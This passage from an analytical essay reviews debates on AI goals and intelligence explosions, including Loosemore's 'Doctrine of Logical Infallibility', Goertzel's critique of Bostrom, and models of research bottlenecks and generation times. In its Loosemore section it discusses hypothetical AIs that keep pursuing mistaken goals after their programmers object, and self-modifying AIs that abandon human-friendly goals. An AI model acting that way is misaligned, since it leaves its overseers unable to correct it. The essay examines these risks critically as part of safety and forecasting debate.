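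Goertzel was right that engineers don't pick minds at random, and the institute's supporters should have dropped the random-minds argument sooner. But a deliberately designed mind can still turn out differently from what its designers intended, especially if nobody can specify what they want. His idea about drifting goals is also less reassuring than he suggested, because if experience can lead a machine to abandon a goal about Mickey Mouse, it can also lead one to abandon kindness.

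Goertzel ended by admitting that both sides had strong intuitions and weak arguments. He felt strongly that OpenCog, properly raised, would become a benevolent human-level intelligence, but could fully defend only the claim that this was plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either a watertight argument or a lot of hysteria. This seems an accurate description of how democratic societies work, but it leaves open who should carry the burden of proof when the people starting the project accept that it might kill everyone.

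### Loosemore's argument about goals

Loosemore disagreed with the institute about what a superintelligence would want, however quickly it arrived. He made the argument in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an article for the IEET, and then at greater length in a conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). In the paper, he attacked stories about well-meant goals going wrong. In one, a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, which comes from Yudkowsky, an AI trained to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

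Loosemore thinks these stories contradict themselves. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its knowledge could be out of date, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had to cut its reasoning short for lack of resources. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, it has good reason to think they may be right, yet in the story it has to answer "I don't care". This answer assumes that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence that its reasoning went wrong can make it reconsider. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

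Loosemore blames the doctrine on a picture of AI in which a machine reasons with explicit propositions and maximises a number that represents how desirable each state of the world is. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. The machine's motives would then be spread across the whole system, with no single goal statement to get wrong. He notes that nobody has built a human-level machine of the logical kind, whereas he counts the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm relaxation intelligences.

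He went further and concluded that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its own contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm system, so it would "never" become one of the monsters in the stories. In a version for the forum LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that the redesign would probably make the AI safer.

Rob Bensinger had answered the earlier article by arguing that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did, but would act on that knowledge only if its goals already required it. Its makers have to supply those goals at the start, when the machine is not yet clever enough to work out what they mean. By the time it is clever enough, its existing goals may give it no reason to change them. A commenter made the same point about the 2014 paper in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*,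 arguing that the machine would listen to its programmers' protests, understand that they now saw its goal as a mistake, and continue to pursue it.

Loosemore complained that Bensinger was answering an argument he had not made. He said his own argument did not assume that machines share human values, because it identified a logical inconsistency. But distinguishing understanding from caring removes that inconsistency. A machine that knows it is fallible has reason to doubt its beliefs, including those about how to reach its goal, but no reason to abandon the goal unless the goal was to do what its makers intended. A machine that pursues smiley faces while knowing that nobody else wants them is therefore logically consistent, though still dangerous.

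Loosemore's point about design is stronger. Motives built from thousands of constraints may well be less likely to fail in the absurd ways that a one-line goal can, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are closer to his swarm design than to a logic engine. But the seven billion people he uses as examples include many who know exactly what others want and hurt them anyway.

Loosemore's argument also fits awkwardly with the 2011 essay. He expects a flawed AI to become safe by rewriting itself, but the essay's fallback is an AI that runs the same software on faster hardware. That AI would keep whatever motives it started with. Loosemore could answer that it would correct itself before speeding up, since he expects a logical AI to notice the contradiction on its first day.

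### Goertzel's answer to Bostrom

Bostrom's book gave the institute's ideas a much larger audience, though Goertzel thought nearly all of them had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing. In his review, Goertzel reduces the position that Bostrom and Yudkowsky share to six claims. He agrees that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that people will usually be unable to predict how such a machine will develop, and that an AGI free to modify itself will probably abandon its original human-friendly goals. He partly agrees that its new goals will have little to do with human values. He disagrees mainly with the last claim, that the human race will quite likely end as a result.

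This disagreement is narrower than the one in 2010. Goertzel doubted then that human values were particularly fragile. He now credits Yudkowsky with arguing elegantly that they are, at least when someone tries to sum them up in a short instruction. He sees this fragility as a problem for machines built to maximise a reward. He thinks an AGI that absorbed its values by living among people might avoid the problem, but admits it could still learn the wrong lessons.

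Goertzel is unimpressed by Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with almost any goal. He replies that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao. He argues that we should ask which goals the AGIs that people build and teach will probably have. He also suspects that machines determined to preserve their goals would lose out to machines free to create successors quite unlike themselves. This is a reasonable objection to Omohundro and Bostrom, but it isn't reassuring, because humans would then share the world with whichever machines were best at producing powerful successors.

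Goertzel's main criticism is that Bostrom keeps moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Goertzel himself estimates that the odds of advanced AGI killing everyone are "not that high", and that the odds of AGI saving us from terrorists armed with other advanced technologies are "pretty high". He acknowledges that these estimates are subjective too.

The practical dispute was over who should build AGI. Bostrom had considered an international project under extremely tight control, with its scientists perhaps cut off from the outside world. Goertzel wanted open-source development, as in OpenCog, where many people could contribute technical and moral insight. He accepted that someone with bad aims could copy the code and use it to build killer robots or an evil superintelligence. He guessed that several AGIs, built in different places for different purposes, would prevent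 disaster better than a single project, though he called this open to debate.

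## 2012 to 2026: citations, criticism and the later debate over bottlenecks

Springer's 2012 reprint of the essay included a commentary by Peter Bishop, who described himself as "a professional futurist, not a computer scientist". Bishop looked for assumptions in the essay that might be false. He treated each plausible alternative as another possible future and saw no need to decide which one was correct. He left the technical details to others, so he did not test the essay's answers to Sandberg's bottlenecks.

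### Bishop's commentary

Bishop began with the essay's prerequisite that the first AGI must understand its own design. He pointed out that people don't understand their own design, and that they might build an AGI without ever understanding it, because the AGI might not work the way a brain does. His main example was a neural network. It has no ordinary program to read, and Bishop thought it "literally impossible" to understand why it reaches its judgments. An AGI of this kind might understand itself no better than its makers do.

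Loosemore and Goertzel could answer that faster hardware and extra copies would help even an AGI with no insight into itself. They could also say that Bishop asks for too much understanding. Engineers can't explain most of a neural network's individual judgments, but they know its structure and how they trained it, and they regularly improve both. AI systems have started to do the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, which found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. This reply keeps the essay's conclusion but weakens its "absolute prerequisite", because the AGI would have to know how to build AI systems, which is much less than understanding its own mind.

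Bishop also thought that Loosemore and Goertzel pictured the first AGI as a single machine, perhaps a huge supercomputer. He expected AGIs to work in teams, as human engineers do, with each member contributing its own expertise, and he noted that Loosemore and Goertzel assume teamwork themselves when they discuss bandwidth. They would have little to dispute here, since their "instant community" of copied experts is a team. But copies of one expert all know the same things, so their owners would have to train some of them in other fields, which might delay the start of an explosion but wouldn't prevent it.

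Bishop's last doubt was about speed. He accepted that machine intelligence would keep developing after the first AGI, because he found it hard to believe that it would be the last intelligent device anyone invented. But the only precedent for one intelligence creating another would be humans creating AGI, and he estimated that this would have taken about 50,000 years. He thought it "quite a stretch" to go from that to 100H in a short but undefined time. He compared the argument to counting angels on the head of a pin.

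Loosemore and Goertzel could reply that they never committed to a rate. If so, Bishop disagrees with the word "rapid" in their abstract but with little in the essay itself. They could add that 50,000 years is a poor guide, because for nearly all that time nobody was trying to build an intelligent machine. That is a fair answer, but it leaves no precedent for a fast explosion.

### Who cited the essay

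Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, lists the essay among more than 300 references. The survey describes three ways AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. In one, AGIs on fast computers develop ever faster computers, which is the route Loosemore and Goertzel rely on most. But the survey cites other works for these scenarios, including Good's 1965 paper and a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

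The same two authors used the essay more specifically in a 2017 book chapter. In a note, they credit Loosemore and Goertzel with suggesting that a shortage of capable researchers holds companies back more than the difficulty of running physical experiments does. The essay's answer about slow experiments depends mainly on this argument.

Yudkowsky did not cite the essay in his 2013 report on the same question. For an overview, he recommended Chalmers's paper, the replies to it, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter from the same Springer volume as the essay.

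The essay therefore seems to have had little influence. One likely reason is that it gave later researchers nothing to measure or extend. The reprint has only seven references, including Good, Chalmers and an email from Sandberg. None is a study of how research output depends on staff and equipment, which is the main subject of later work on bottlenecks.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to replace informal arguments with formulas. He asked how much more an AI would improve if it used each improvement in its thinking to look for the next one. If returns were poor enough, progress would gradually stall. For example, if each tenfold increase in effort added only a fixed amount to performance, the AI would soon need a huge increase in effort for each small gain.

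To show how much small differences can matter, Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor produces an average of k new neutrons through fission. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to produce the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

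Although Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, his example is relevant to the essay's remark that the processes behind a fast explosion and a slow one differ only in a "fairly minor" way. The physics of a slow reactor and a fast one is also much the same, but Fermi had time to shut his reactor down only because it was slow.

### Can researchers replace computers?

Whitfill and Wu study a narrower kind of intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software while the supply of computers stays fixed. This excludes the faster hardware that Loosemore and Goertzel fall back on. Whitfill and Wu ask whether research would stall for lack of compute, the processing power that experiments need. They don't cite the essay, and took the question from a more recent debate about AI research.

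In their model, A is the quality of an AI company's algorithms, K is the compute it uses for research, and L is the amount of thinking its researchers do, whether they are people or machines. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here θ sets the overall scale, φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. F combines compute and labour into one quantity of effective research:

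F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. The key number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose γ is one half and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, effective research rises about 266 times. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), it rises about 32 times. If σ is one half, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could raise it further than that. This last case is exactly Amdahl's law, with γ as the share of research that nobody can speed up.

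Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, better algorithms let the same computers run more of them, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu show that growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. They cite a survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found that this condition might hold but that the evidence was mixed. If σ is below 1, limited compute caps effective research, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

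To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a company that minimises its costs should increase its compute per employee by about σ per cent. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted one version of the model with compute as the input, and another with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its leading models, on the theory that bigger models need bigger experiments.

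| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

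The two versions give opposite answers because they use different units to measure what the same spending bought. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the version that counts compute itself, they were buying more of something that had become much cheaper, as expected if compute can replace staff. The other version counts near-frontier experiments, which had each become more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies paid for them anyway, as expected if research couldn't proceed without them.

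Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu say their checks give qualitatively similar answers, but one check gives an estimate of 0.89 for the first version. That is below 1, the value at which the model's conclusion reverses, although the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out 1. The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data provide very little evidence about the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

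Much then depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a hope close to the essay's "clever micro-experiments". In Whitfill and Wu's second version, being able to learn from experiments that are smaller by a fixed factor doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Physical experiments raise a different difficulty, because a bigger computer doesn't make a crystal grow faster. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a researcher choosing which hypotheses to test. More intelligent researchers made the best available choice more often, but their tests took just as long. A researcher who deliberately made the best choice 90% of the time finished up to 8.9 times as fast as one who did so 10% of the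 time. When each test took 100 times as long, even a researcher who always made the best choice needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

This result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. It fixes the length of a test, which Loosemore and Goertzel deny is fixed, and its scale ends at the perfect chooser, so it cannot represent a 1,000H machine. The simulation still usefully illustrates what they would lose if they were wrong that experiments could be quicker.

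Luuk, who doesn't cite the essay either, includes the philosopher David Thorstad's article *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* among several sceptical works. Luuk summarises them as arguing that the case for a singularity often rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth or about what extra intelligence would achieve in practice. Both criticisms apply to Loosemore and Goertzel's assumptions about positive feedback and the value of faster thinking, though part of the first doesn't apply because their deadline is loose.

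### How long each round takes

Many models of self-improvement treat it as a continuous process, using an equation such as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is now some measure of AI capability. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, and if r is above 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time. Nobody expects a real machine to reach infinite capability, but such models might describe part of its growth.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that in practice, improvement comes in rounds. Someone designs a system, trains it and puts it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity by then, however much each round adds. But if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion that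 Chalmers described, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and even a fixed gain per round would take capability to infinity.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Huge gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years, capability doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, even if it multiplies by 2^A every round. Rounds of 1/n^1.01 years shrink fast enough, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

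Loosemore and Goertzel's argument requires only a thousandfold increase in capability, so Ord's doubts about infinite growth don't undermine it. But the answer to Sandberg's question about speed depends largely on generation time, the length of each round of improvement. If every round doubled capability, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years with two-year rounds, or two and a half years with three-month rounds.

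Rounds of AI development vary in length. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to the light-based machines that print the most advanced chips, months to improve how companies train large models, and seconds to redesign the software around a finished model. He expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else changes. This is a problem for the essay's argument, because the hardware improvements it relies on include some of the slowest.

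Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while automation shortens each round, settle into fast exponential growth once the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally level off. This could still be dangerously fast. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would take one year.

Ord's paper does not cite the essay. It draws on the economics of growth and on earlier models by Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1985, Solomonoff described the loop in which faster computers design faster computers, 26 years before Loosemore and Goertzel used it as their fallback argument.

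Ord also notes that recent models mostly measure how many AI researchers the available computers can run, so they describe a "labour explosion" rather than growth in depth of thought. The essay shares this gap, because the most developed parts of its case, copying and higher clock speed, are also gains in the amount of labour. Depth of thought is much harder to model because nobody agrees on how to measure it. In chess, progress looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already raised this problem about scales of intelligence.

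### What has happened since 2011

In 2011 Loosemore and Goertzel called investment in AGI "noticeably weak", and they were right to expect a boom. They also predicted that advances in neighbouring fields would keep reducing the investment needed to build an AGI capable of starting an explosion, but the leading companies came to need more. Whitfill and Wu attribute much of the variation in their data to companies using more and more compute for training. The prediction had some basis, since better algorithms do make any given level of performance cheaper, but the leading companies used the savings to build more capable systems.

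This also makes the essay's slower scenario more likely, the one in which the first AGI needs a supercomputer and few copies can exist at first.

The essay also drew too sharp a line at the start of the explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel expected "just growth as usual" until a fully qualified AGI arrived, but AI began helping with AI research well before any system met their definition. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, in 2022. By 2026 AI was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Whitfill and Wu are comfortable ignoring AI's contribution to research up to 2023, but they call 2024 a borderline case.

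Forecasters have been much more willing than Loosemore and Goertzel to give dates. Whitfill and Wu cite two influential works by former OpenAI researchers. *Situational Awareness* projected superintelligence through self-improvement by the end of the decade, and *AI 2027* projected it for 2027. Erdil and colleagues' mixed evidence on the returns to research gives much less support for a precise date. The essay sets no deadline, so its conclusion is compatible with either view.

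Early measurements of AI capability may not show how its growth will continue. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under many models, growth like this would reach infinity on a definite date, but the same figures also fit a curve that never reaches infinity. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, because how far and how fast those times can fall would be better evidence of what comes next.
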